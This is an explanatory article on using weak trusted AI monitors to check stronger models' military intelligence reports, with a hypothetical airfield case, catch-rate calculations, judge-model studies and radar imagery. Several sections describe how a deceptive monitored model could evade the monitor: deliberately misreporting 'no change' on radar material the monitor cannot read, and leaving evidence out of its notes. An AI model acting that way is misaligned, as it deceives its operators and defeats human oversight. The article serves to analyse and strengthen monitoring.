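# Weak trusted monitors and specialized military data: imagery, signals intelligence and classified context

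## What a trusted monitor does in an intelligence unit

A trusted monitor is an AI model that reads the output of a stronger AI model, called the monitored model, and scores how suspicious that output is. The operators want the monitored model's skill but do not assume it will behave well. They judge the weaker monitor very unlikely to deceive them. People read the outputs with the highest scores and few of the others. The idea comes from AI control, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to get useful work from capable models even if some of them are working against their operators.

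Military intelligence has an obvious need for such a check, because there is far more material than analysts can read and a false report can do serious harm. But the check is hard to run there, because the material includes radar images, intercepted signals, military jargon and secret files, and a small commercial model has had little or no training on any of these.

Operators use a weaker model as the monitor because they can test whether it is capable of sustained deception, which is difficult. The model would have to recognize when someone was testing it, behave well for the whole test, and keep its plans out of any reasoning the testers could read. If it fails at these things badly and repeatedly, the operators have grounds for taking its scores as sincere. A second copy of the strong model would be open to the same doubts as the first. If training left the strong model with a tendency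 to hide things, both copies have it, and one could approve the other's false reports. A different model of equal ability may not share the flaw, but the operators would be no better able to rule it out.

"Trusted" here means honest, not expert. A monitor can be fully trusted in this sense and still be unable to tell a parked bomber from a fuel truck. Trust and expertise even tend to conflict, because the weakness that makes a model a poor deceiver often makes it a poor analyst.

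### The airfield case

A hypothetical intelligence unit watches 200 sites, including a foreign airfield. Its images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which is carried on aircraft or satellites and works at night and through cloud. It also has signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications, radar emissions and other electronic signals. Its analysts have time to re-examine ten reports a day.

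1. Overnight a satellite takes three radar images of the airfield. Receivers pick up a few minutes of radio traffic from the control tower and a burst from an air-defence radar.
2. The monitored model takes in all of this, along with last week's images and the unit's files on the site, and writes its report: "no change".
3. The monitor receives the report and some of the evidence, say one of the three images, a transcript of the radio traffic and the monitored model's working notes. Its instructions ask how likely it is that the report is wrong or misleading in a way that matters, on a scale from 0 to 100. It returns 12.
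4. Software ranks the day's 200 reports by score. Analysts take the top ten, open the original images and recordings, and make the comparison themselves. A score of 12 comes nowhere near the top ten, so nobody looks at the airfield again that day.

Now suppose four bombers landed during the night. The report is false, and the 12 decided that no human would find out.

The monitor sees only part of the evidence because a text-only model cannot process images, long inputs take time and computing power, and access rules may bar the monitor from files that another system can open. The ten reports a day are the unit's review budget, the number of flagged outputs that analysts have time to examine. Because this number is fixed, only the order of the scores matters, and a monitor that gave every report the same score, high or low, would be useless.

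A report of "no change" is also unusually hard to check, because the monitor has to search the whole image for anything the monitored model left out. If the model reports six new aircraft on the eastern apron, the monitor can look there.

### What the monitor may need to know

A monitor can catch the bombers in the image only if it can read raw data. In a radar image, an aircraft can appear as a cluster of bright points, and the pattern shifts with the angle of the radar. Training on ordinary photographs only partly prepares a model to read such images. The recordings are harder still, because an air-defence radar emits a train of pulses, and a typical language model can't accept one as input unless another tool first turns it into text or a picture.

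A monitor also needs to understand the vocabulary of the report. For example, the report might read "AOB unchanged", where AOB stands for air order of battle, the tally of units and aircraft at an airfield. A monitor that can't interpret the abbreviation can't check the claim against the evidence, even if it interprets radar data well.

Some facts exist only in classified files. If no bombers arrive in the story, the image might show only two fuel trucks beside a shelter at the north end of the field, with the same number of aircraft as before. But a restricted file records that trucks stood by that same shelter on the eve of each of the last three missile launches. A monitor can't work out this fact through general ability, and at present it would have to find it in its input. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, from March 2026,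 models on classified networks could read classified data but did not learn from it, though the Pentagon was planning to change that.

Even when the file is somewhere in the building, the monitor may not have access to it. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* covers an October 2026 memo in which the deputy secretary complained that outdated classification procedures lead to wrong classifications and trap vital data in "stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of AI tools to modernize the process. A monitor cut off from the file by such a barrier would score the fuel-truck report incorrectly, without any intent to deceive.

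A monitor can catch some bad reports without any of this knowledge. If the monitored model's notes list four new radar returns near the hangars and its report reads "no change", a monitor could flag the contradiction without understanding radar. This only works if the notes are a fair record of what the monitored model found, and a model trying to hide the bombers could leave them out of the notes too. Still, checking a task is a different skill from doing it, so a model's success at finding aircraft in radar images is indirect evidence of how well it would catch another model's false report about them. Most published tests measure only how well a model finds the aircraft.

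### Two gaps

A monitor can perform poorly because it is a weaker model or because the data are unfamiliar to it. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the monitored model and the monitor on the same task. The domain gap is the drop in a model's performance from ordinary data to specialized military data. Both models have a domain gap, and the gaps may differ in size.

Some invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose each model looks at 100 pairs of airfield pictures and has to decide whether anything changed within each pair.

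| | Correct on ordinary aerial photographs | Correct on radar images | Domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored model | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Trusted monitor | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Capability gap | 10 | 30 | |

On photographs the monitor trails by 10 points, which may be tolerable. On radar images it trails by 30. The extra 20 points are the difference between the two domain gaps, 35 minus 15. In general:

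capability gap on military data = capability gap on ordinary data + (monitor's domain gap − monitored model's domain gap)

If specialized data hurt both models equally, both would do worse work, but the capability gap would stay the same. If the data hurt the monitor more, operators who measured the gap on everyday material would underestimate it. In this example the monitor also ends at 50 out of 100 on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than guessing if changed and unchanged pairs are equally common.

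### Honest error and deliberate misreporting

The monitored model could have left the four bombers out of its report because it mistook them for background clutter, which is an honest error, or it could have detected them and deliberately misreported "no change". The monitor receives the same text in both cases.

Honest errors are most common on difficult material, such as odd viewing angles and half-covered aircraft, and analysts who check a random sample of reports will learn fairly soon how common they are. Deliberate false reports depend on what the model is trying to achieve, so there might be only one in a year, on the night it matters most. If the unit's analysts picked their ten reports at random, they would have a 5% chance of opening that one. A deceptive model would also have reason to misreport on radar images or coded traffic, where the monitor is weakest, rather than on a clear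 photograph. A monitor's average performance can therefore overstate its protection against deliberate misreporting, which depends on how it does on the material it handles worst.

The response also differs. After an honest error, the unit can order another image or routinely send reports on similar scenes to a human. After a deliberate error, it has to stop relying on the model and recheck everything the model wrote. A suspicion score doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so analysts have to work that out from the notes and the pattern across many reports.

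AI control researchers designed trusted monitoring with deliberate errors in mind, but a false "no change" leaves a commander badly off whether it is deliberate or accidental. The monitor is trusted because its own mistakes are all presumed honest, but that presumption doesn't help anyone notice the bombers.

### Commercial models on US classified networks in late 2026

Apart from the monitor, much of the airfield case resembles current practice. The Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates. People familiar with Maven described its use to the BBC in October 2026, in a report that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Analysts rely on Maven for satellite imagery and drone footage, and the data then went into Anthropic's Claude and other language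 models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. According to a source who had seen a demonstration, officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. A one-page brief contains far less than the raw image, so a reader further up the chain has little chance of noticing what a model left out.

The set of models changed a good deal during the year. Anthropic was the first company approved for classified settings, and xAI, which makes Grok, became the second in February, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). In May, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), listed eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.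 The agreements cover two network tiers, Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Impact Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

An agreement does not show that a model is in use. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* noted at the time that Reflection had yet to release a model, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were also included to supply computing. It listed the expected uses as analysis, logistics and large-scale data processing. According to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*, the department spoke of data synthesis and situational understanding, and officials gave no detail on exact uses.

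The most specific statement comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. This is decent evidence that the two models run on Maven but poor evidence of how well they perform, because Michael was relaying users' impressions while defending the switch. He also said in September that Maven had moved off Anthropic months earlier, but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in use around the end of September, including in operations against Iran.

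That overlap has ended. The department broke with Anthropic in February and announced in early October that it had stopped using the company's products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reported. In November the Pentagon's AI office, which supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office, and existing programmes were to continue under the new name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The department is also looking for AI tools to track space and missile threats from several kinds of data, including classified intelligence reports, according to ExecutiveGov.

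The military's better-known chatbot service, GenAI.mil, is an unclassified platform. The version of ChatGPT that joined it on 31 August is approved for unclassified work only, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. One official told Vincent that it offered no API access, the programming connection a unit would normally need to pass one model's output automatically to another.

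The closest published counterpart to a trusted monitor for classified work is the set of safeguards in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, runs its own safety software around them and has staff with security clearances in the loop. The software includes classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI says are meant to verify that nobody crosses its red lines on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Because these checks concern what people use the model for, they could miss a false "no change" about a foreign airfield, which crosses none of those lines. The intercepts in the airfield case may not be covered at all, since OpenAI added in March that it would need a new agreement to serve the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security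 Agency, which leads American signals intelligence.

Neither the department's announcement, nor the press coverage of these deployments, nor OpenAI's description of its safeguards mentions a weaker model that scores a stronger one's intelligence reports for deception. This is only limited evidence that no such monitor exists, because officials have disclosed little about how units use any of these models.

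## How missing knowledge becomes missed cases and false alarms

Nobody appears to have published a catch rate for a monitor that reads intelligence reports. But signal detection theory, the branch of statistics for telling signal from noise, gives a way to estimate how many missed cases and false alarms a monitor's lack of knowledge would cause.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are the shares of bad and good outputs, respectively, that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate but produces more flags than analysts can review. The useful measure is therefore the catch rate at a false-alarm rate the analysts can handle.

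The number of missed cases and false alarms depends on how well the monitor's scores separate good reports from bad ones. Suppose the scores of good reports form a bell curve, and the scores of bad reports form a second bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide, and the scores can't distinguish good reports from bad ones. At d′ = 3 the curves overlap only a little, and on a test with equal numbers of good and bad reports the monitor could sort 93% correctly. At d′ = 1.5 it could sort 77% correctly.

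To get a catch rate, put the average good score at 0 and the average bad score at d′, and flag every report that scores above a threshold z. The false-alarm rate is the share of the good curve above z, so choosing one fixes the other. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires z = 2.33. The catch rate is the share of the bad curve above the same threshold:

catch rate = Φ(d′ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50%, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate needs a d′ of 2.33 to catch half the bad reports.

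Real scores won't follow the curves exactly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the result depends on the few good reports with the highest scores, which is where a bell curve is least reliable. The formula is therefore better for seeing how the quantities change together than for predicting a particular monitor's catch rate.

### Ten bad reports in 10,000

In an example with invented numbers, a large intelligence organization produces 10,000 reports a day, ten of them bad, and its analysts can review about 100. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the good reports, those false alarms alone will take up all the analysts' review time.

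| Monitor | Catch rate | Bad reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3 on all material | 75% | 7 or 8 a day |
| d′ = 1.5 on all material | 20% | 2 a day |
| d′ = 3 on 60% of the material, random flags on the rest; bad reports spread evenly | 45% | 4 or 5 a day |
| The same monitor; every bad report in the part it cannot read | 1% | 1 every ten days |

Halving d′ removes almost three quarters of the catches because the threshold is so high that a small downward shift in the scores of bad cases puts most of them below it. The 45% is a weighted average, 0.6 × 75% plus 0.4 × 1%.

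The last two rows describe the same monitor with the same scores and differ only in where the bad reports fall. A deceptive model would aim for the situation in the last row, and would only have to guess that a small commercial model has trouble with radar pulses. Honest errors probably fall somewhere between the two rows, because some of what is difficult for the monitored model is also unreadable to the monitor.

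When errors aren't random, the catch rate on the category the monitor understands least matters more than the average. A similar problem arises when researchers use one model to grade another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that the resulting estimates can be biased when the judge performs unevenly across the material, and allows for separate error rates in different regions of that material.

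Moving the reviews around doesn't help much. If analysts ignored the unreadable 40% and used all 100 reviews on the rest, the average catch rate would rise from 45% to just under 49%, but a false report in the unreadable part would have no chance of being caught. If they used all 100 on random picks from the unreadable part, they would open 2.5% of it.

### When unfamiliar reports look suspicious

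The monitor may well flag unfamiliar reports more often than familiar ones, although the example assumed that it does not. An ordinary report on an air-defence site could look evasive to a model whose training data did not include the abbreviations.

Suppose the monitor flags 5% of the 4,000 unfamiliar reports each day instead of 1%. That makes 200 flags, twice the whole review budget, and the familiar reports add another 60. The operators would have to raise the threshold until only 100 flags were left. By the formula, about 80 of those would still come from unfamiliar reports, on which the monitor does no better than chance, and its catch rate on familiar reports would fall from 75% to about 61%. The overall catch rate would drop to 37%, even if the bad reports were spread evenly across all the material.

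Setting a separate threshold for each kind of material would undo this damage. If the operators set each one to give 1% false alarms, they would again catch 45% of cases in the material the monitor can read, but still only 1% in the material it can't.

The monitor could also err the other way and give every unfamiliar report a low score. It would then catch none of the bad ones, which is worse than flagging at random. This error would also be harder to notice. Analysts would complain about 260 flags within a day, but if the monitor never flagged a radar report, they couldn't tell from that alone whether it was missing bad reports or had none to flag.

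### Whether a monitor must be able to do the task

All this assumes that a monitor with little knowledge of the material has a low d′. There is a reasonable argument that it needn't, because a monitor might be able to check work it could never have done. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, while checking a single candidate doesn't.

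The rule has exceptions even in theory. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are acceptable. It compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge is still difficult to draw. Intelligence summaries are often like this. A night's radio traffic can be summarized in hundreds of acceptable ways, and writing one such summary may be easier than deciding whether a given summary has left out something that matters.

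In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open-weight models on 150 simple facts they had invented, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize a true statement before they could produce the answer themselves. Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

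This helps a monitor only if the fact appeared often enough in its training data. When a fact appeared too rarely, the models could neither produce it nor check it. Winning lottery numbers get little lasting coverage, and the commercial models never became fully reliable at both producing and checking them for any year. The contents of a restricted file about fuel trucks at a foreign airfield are more obscure than lottery numbers.

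Two other findings are a problem for monitoring. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A monitor retrained on the news that a squadron had moved might therefore accept a report that placed it at either base, and a false report of "no change" usually repeats old facts. Also, the smallest GPT 5.4 model sensibly declined most questions on the more obscure subjects, where it would nearly always have been wrong, but it still gave verdicts when the researchers asked it to check an answer. So operators can't count on a small monitor to flag the cases it lacks the knowledge to judge.

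Easy checking also depends on the monitor being able to read the evidence. A monitor can check a factorization by multiplying the factors and comparing the result with the original number. But it can't check a report against a radar image it can't interpret. Even ordinary aerial pictures can cause this problem. *M4FC* (2025), a collection of fact-checking tests, found that many models could recognize where a photograph was taken but struggled to match it to the satellite view of the same place.

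### Weaker models as judges of stronger ones

In the largest of the recent studies, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without an answer key. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but the results also depended heavily on the strength of the model being checked. Qwen2.5-72B, a mid-sized open-weight model, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' wrong answers looked right because the models reasoned consistently from an early mistake, whereas weak models often contradicted themselves.

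This is bad for trusted monitoring, which by design uses a weak model to check a strong model's work. The models in the study are well behind those of late 2026, but the pattern held when the researchers added a much larger model, and it has more to do with the gap in capability between two models than with how capable either one is.

The study also shows how a lack of ability produces false alarms. Checkers tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution they were checking. On hard problems their own answer was often wrong, and this mistake appeared in 39% of the cases where they rejected a correct solution. On the hardest material, a more capable checker hardly helped. Accuracy levelled off at around 65% in mathematics (chance is 50%) and stayed flat in the other subjects.

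In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a way to help the weaker model, testing five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles with all the evidence in view of the judge. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems but were right 76–91% of the time when checking answers, which supports the idea that checking is easier. A second copy of the stronger model then criticized each answer before the weaker model judged it. In three of the five pairs, this raised the judge's score, which counts right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points. One of those judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself.

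The other two pairs showed no gain, as the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge mostly summarized the criticism instead of testing it. A critic seems to help when it knows something the judge doesn't and can point to where the judge can check it. An intelligence unit would struggle to meet either condition. A critic that understands radar better than the monitor would probably be another strong model, which the operators have no more reason to trust than the model being monitored. And if the critic points to four bright returns beside a hangar, a monitor that can't read the image would have to accept the claim without checking it.

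In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of claims about little-known technologies. Human judges without expertise improved from 41% to 58% correct. Weaker models mostly did not improve as much. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Panels of several models did no better, which is consistent with different models making the same mistakes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already judged most of the claims correctly before the debate, but a monitor reviewing classified files wouldn't start with that advantage.

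Older experiments found debate most useful when the evidence was hidden from the judge, which sounds closer to the airfield case. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges who couldn't see a story answered questions about it better after a debate, but a judge that was merely less capable than the debaters gained nothing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) found a similar split, with mixed results when the judge could see everything. But debate needs an opponent with access to the evidence and an incentive to expose the error, and in the airfield case only the monitored model has access to all the evidence. This is closer to consultancy, where a single model argues for its own answer, and consultancy didn't improve human judgment in experiments by Carro and colleagues.

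### Model judges in expert fields

Law and medicine are probably the closest substitutes for intelligence work in published research, because both have their own vocabulary and an outsider may be unable to see an error.

The most encouraging figures come from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compares a model's verdicts with those of human raters. The model marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answer in front of it. The published percentages imply that it caught 97% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejected 15% of the right ones. That false-alarm rate makes the result less reassuring than the 88% overall agreement suggests. At 10,000 reports a day, it would mean about 1,500 needless reviews.

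By the same formula, a catch rate of 97% with 15% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9. This real model judge is therefore about as good as the "good" monitor in the invented example, which has d′ = 3. If the operators tightened the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms, the judge would catch about 71%. However, the judge was given the official answer, which a monitor reading an airfield report would not have.

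Giving a judge the correct answer doesn't always make its marks reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o marked several models' papers from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which deals with public procurement law. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave every paper a higher mark than the human examiners did and failed to separate the much better papers from the much worse. It agreed closely with the examiners on style but differed widely on legal substance. This was one exam and an old model, but a judge that gives good and bad work the same mark has a d′ near zero, even if its comments sound knowledgeable.

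Medicine has similar cases with newer models. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each marked 200 answers. Where the experts disagreed with the model judges, the judges had tended to reward wording that overlapped with the reference answer and to miss errors of context. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), reports that model judges did poorly at spotting invented content in clinical summaries and confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones. A "no change" report depends mostly on the same distinction between what is new and what was already there.

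Judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), and that is a dangerous error for a monitor to make. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marking physics problems came closer to the human marks when given a correct solution and moved further away when given a false one. If the monitor's only account of a radar image is the monitored model's own notes, the model under suspicion supplies the reference used to judge it, and a false one could mislead the monitor.

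At least one result points the other way. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual human experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The comparison used ten pairs and 50 human judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The task was also to choose the better report from plain text, which the model could read as well as anyone. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between models and a legal expert in most of its settings, but its sample of 30 documents is also too small to settle much.

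### From a benchmark score to a catch rate

The formula can also roughly convert a model's accuracy on a task benchmark into a catch rate. If half the cases in a yes-or-no test are positive and the model errs equally often in both directions, its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), because the best threshold lies midway between the two averages. The table applies this to the invented airfield scores, in which the monitored model scored 95% on photographs and 80% on radar, and the monitor scored 85% and 50%.

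| Correct on the test | d′ | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.3 | 83% |
| 85% | 2.1 | 40% |
| 80% | 1.7 | 26% |
| 50% | 0 | 1% |

With a tight review budget, the monitor's 10-point deficit on ordinary photographs lowers the share of false reports it catches from 83% to 40%. A score of 80% on radar images, though respectable on a benchmark, would mean missing three out of four false reports.

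The conversion assumes that the monitor's suspicion depends only on this one skill, so its estimates can be too high or too low. A monitor that performs at chance on radar images could still catch a report that contradicts the monitored model's notes. But a low benchmark score is decent evidence that the monitor can't check claims against the raw data, so operators should not rely on it to do so.

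A high benchmark score proves much less about how well a model will work as a monitor. The benchmark usually shows the model all the evidence, while a monitor may see only one image out of three. The benchmark's wrong answers also don't come from a stronger model trying to make them look right. The test data may differ from the data in use, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that the accuracy of ready-made checking models varies widely on tasks far from their training.

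Operators can't learn a monitor's catch rate just by running it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems in which a cheap check decides when to call on an expensive one, so the expensive check's verdict is known only for the cases sent to it. Similarly, analysts in an intelligence unit would learn the truth only about the reports they reopen. Consistent scores don't solve this problem, since *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that clustered errors can make a judge look more reliable on standard statistics.

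To measure a catch rate, somebody has to plant reports that are known to be false. For the airfield, a model as strong as the monitored one would write convincing "no change" reports about nights when bombers did arrive. The unit would mix these with honest reports and count how many of the false ones reach the analysts. It would have to repeat the test for radar images, intercepts and every other kind of material, because a good result on one is weak evidence of how well the monitor does on the others.

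## Satellite and radar imagery

Most vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, learned from photographs on the web. Nearly all of these photographs were taken at ground level, with the sky at the top and a vehicle's wheels at the bottom. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models often learn to rely on objects being upright. This is little help with overhead images, where a bomber can point in any direction and its size in the picture depends on the satellite.

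Military targets also take up very little of an image. In a satellite photograph with 50-centimetre pixels, an airfield of 3 km by 1 km covers 12 million pixels and a fuel truck covers about 100. If a model shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels across before processing it, the truck is about three pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

Images of military targets are also scarce. For *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) built their own collection of military scenes because the closest existing one had only 300 annotated images, and commercial suppliers own much of the rest. Camouflage makes the shortage worse because annotators have to make out a target under netting before they can label it.

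An intelligence unit mostly wants to know what changed between two images, but most changes don't matter. In a 12-million-pixel image of an airfield, snow or a lower sun can alter nearly every pixel, while four parked bombers alter perhaps 10,000.

### How radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is harder still for these models, because its images aren't photographs at all. The process has four steps.

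1. The antenna points sideways and down and sends out thousands of short microwave pulses a second.
2. A receiver records the strength of each echo and its phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. The delay gives the distance. The radar can separate two objects if their distances differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies in the pulse. With a B of 600 megahertz, that is 25 centimetres.
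3. In the direction of flight, a single pulse gives a very blurred picture. A 5-metre antenna with a 3-centimetre wavelength has a beam 3.6 km wide at a distance of 600 km. But each object stays in the beam for many pulses, and the phase of its echo shifts predictably as the satellite passes. A computer combines these echoes as if one antenna several kilometres long had received them, which sharpens the picture to about half the length of the real antenna, or 2.5 metres. Keeping the beam on one spot for longer sharpens it further.
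4. The computer turns the result into a grid of pixels, in which a bright pixel means a strong echo. Many public datasets keep only this brightness and discard the phase.

In a radar image, a smooth runway looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the sensor, like a mirror. A corner, such as the one between the side of a truck and the ground, looks very bright because it sends the pulse straight back. Colour and sunlight don't affect how bright either one looks.

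Speckle is a grainy pattern that covers the whole image. Each pixel combines echoes from many small reflectors, such as stones or blades of grass. The echoes arrive slightly out of step, reinforcing one another in some pixels and canceling out in others, so even a uniform field looks grainy. Before any smoothing, about 5% of the pixels in such a field are more than three times as bright as the average. A model could mistake these for small metal objects, or dismiss a small metal object as speckle. Averaging four independent looks at the same ground halves the variation but usually blurs fine detail.

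Radar shadow is the area behind a tall object that the radar pulse can't reach. On level ground its length is h × tan θ, where h is the object's height and θ is the angle between the radar's line of sight and the vertical. At 30°, a 20-metre control tower has a shadow of about 12 metres. The shadow points away from the radar, regardless of the sun's position. No echo comes from inside it, so a truck there is missing from the image, whereas a truck in ordinary shade still appears dimly in a photograph.

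Layover makes tall objects appear to lean towards the radar. The top of the control tower is closer to the sensor than its base, so the top's echo arrives first and the image places the top nearer the radar. The shift is h / tan θ, or about 35 metres for this tower, so the tower can overlap a parked aircraft in the image.

According to Chen and colleagues, a model whose training images were all optical may mistake speckle for ordinary image noise and radar shadow for ordinary shadow, describe strong echoes in terms of colour, or fail to recognize that the image is radar. It may make these errors even after training on a lot of text about SAR, because it never learned to connect that text with the images.

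These effects can also be mistaken for real changes. If the satellite passes on the other side of the airfield the next night, every shadow and every tower in the image leans the other way, although nothing on the ground has moved. A monitor has to distinguish such differences from the arrival of four aircraft.

Few models have had much radar imagery to train on. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 captioned datasets of overhead images from 2016 to 2024, only one of which includes radar. *Preserving the Manifold* (2026) names only two earlier radar models suitable for comparison in zero-shot classification, which means sorting images without training for that task. Those models were trained on about 130,000 and 430,000 image-text pairs, whereas the largest sets of ordinary overhead photographs have millions.

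### Military sites in ordinary satellite photographs

For RRS-10K, Lai and colleagues collected 10,738 optical images of military sites in 24 countries from Google Earth and commercial suppliers. The sites include airports, ports, barracks, training grounds, radar facilities and launch sites, but RRS-10K contains no radar imagery. GPT-5.4 drafted the questions from experts' descriptions and public sources such as *Jane's Defence Weekly*, and people checked them. Half of the eight authors work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. The others are at Hefei University of Technology, United Arab Emirates University and a research institute in Hefei.

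The test has 20 tasks, and 43 vision-language models attempted 19 of them zero-shot. (Nine specialized models attempted the last task, tracing the exact outline of an object, and also did badly.) Most questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Gemini 3 Flash did best with an average of 71%, and the median model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63%.

The closest comparison to a monitor and a monitored model is between models of different sizes in the Qwen3-VL family. The table gives the percentage correct for four of them, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

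| Task | 2B | 4B | 8B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 44 | 63 | 68 | 70 |
| Identify a change between images | 57 | 91 | 89 | 89 |
| Reject claims about absent objects | 96 | 99 | 96 | 96 |
| Decide whether an object is present | 55 | 52 | 61 | 56 |
| Count objects | 25 | 47 | 62 | 56 |
| Judge compass orientation | 15 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| Infer what a facility is for | 10 | 26 | 33 | 49 |

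The 8B model trails a model almost 30 times its size by only 2 points, and the 4B model trails it by 7. The gap becomes serious only with the 2B model, which trails by 25. This is good news for trusted monitoring, because a fairly small model can apparently read these photographs almost as well as a large one.

But a monitor is useful only if it is right when the monitored model is wrong. Models from one family probably share much of their training data, so they may well miscount the same aircraft. The published averages don't measure how often their errors coincide.

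The models did worst by far at drawing a box around a named object, averaging 5%. Gemini 3 Flash and the 235B Qwen model scored exactly zero, while GPT-5.4 scored 50%. Even a model with a poor sense of position should hit the target occasionally, so some models probably gave coordinates in a form that the scoring didn't accept, which may explain part of the low average. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the descriptions of the objects. The next worst tasks were inferring a facility's purpose, at 29%, and judging compass orientation, at 30%.

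The models scored much higher on describing images, but those scores mean little. DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading documents, identified the type of site in 0.2% of cases but scored 89% for its descriptions, because the scoring compares the wording of each description with a reference text. A monitor that describes an airfield fluently may therefore have understood very little of the image.

Lai and colleagues also covered random parts of the images, their closest test of camouflage. The 4B model answered 68% of the questions about these images correctly, and the 8B model 77%. Real camouflage would probably be harder, because people use it to cover the features that identify the target.

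Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. For each of the five commercial models, the published score for calculating areas is identical to its overall average, which looks like a copying error. Two unrelated small models have almost the same results throughout. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored almost 6 points higher than the much newer GPT-5.4. The strongest models of autumn 2026 were not tested, so 71% isn't the current limit.

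RRS-10K therefore gives a rough measure of the capability gap on military photographs, but it does not measure the domain gap. Measuring the domain gap would require testing the same models on matching questions about civilian sites.

### General and radar-trained models on radar images

For radar, *SARVLM* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared general and radar-trained models. The researchers work at Hunan University, the Yuelushan Center for Industrial Innovation and Jining Medical University, all in China. Their models score how well an image and a piece of text match, rather than write answers.

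In the main test, each model had to match 5,000 radar images with their captions. The score averages how often the correct match ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten, and guessing would score 0.1%. The best model trained on web photographs scored 0.5%, and the best one with further training on overhead photographs scored 0.6%. The paper's best radar-trained model scored 31%. Model size mattered much less than training, as even the smallest radar-trained model scored 25%.

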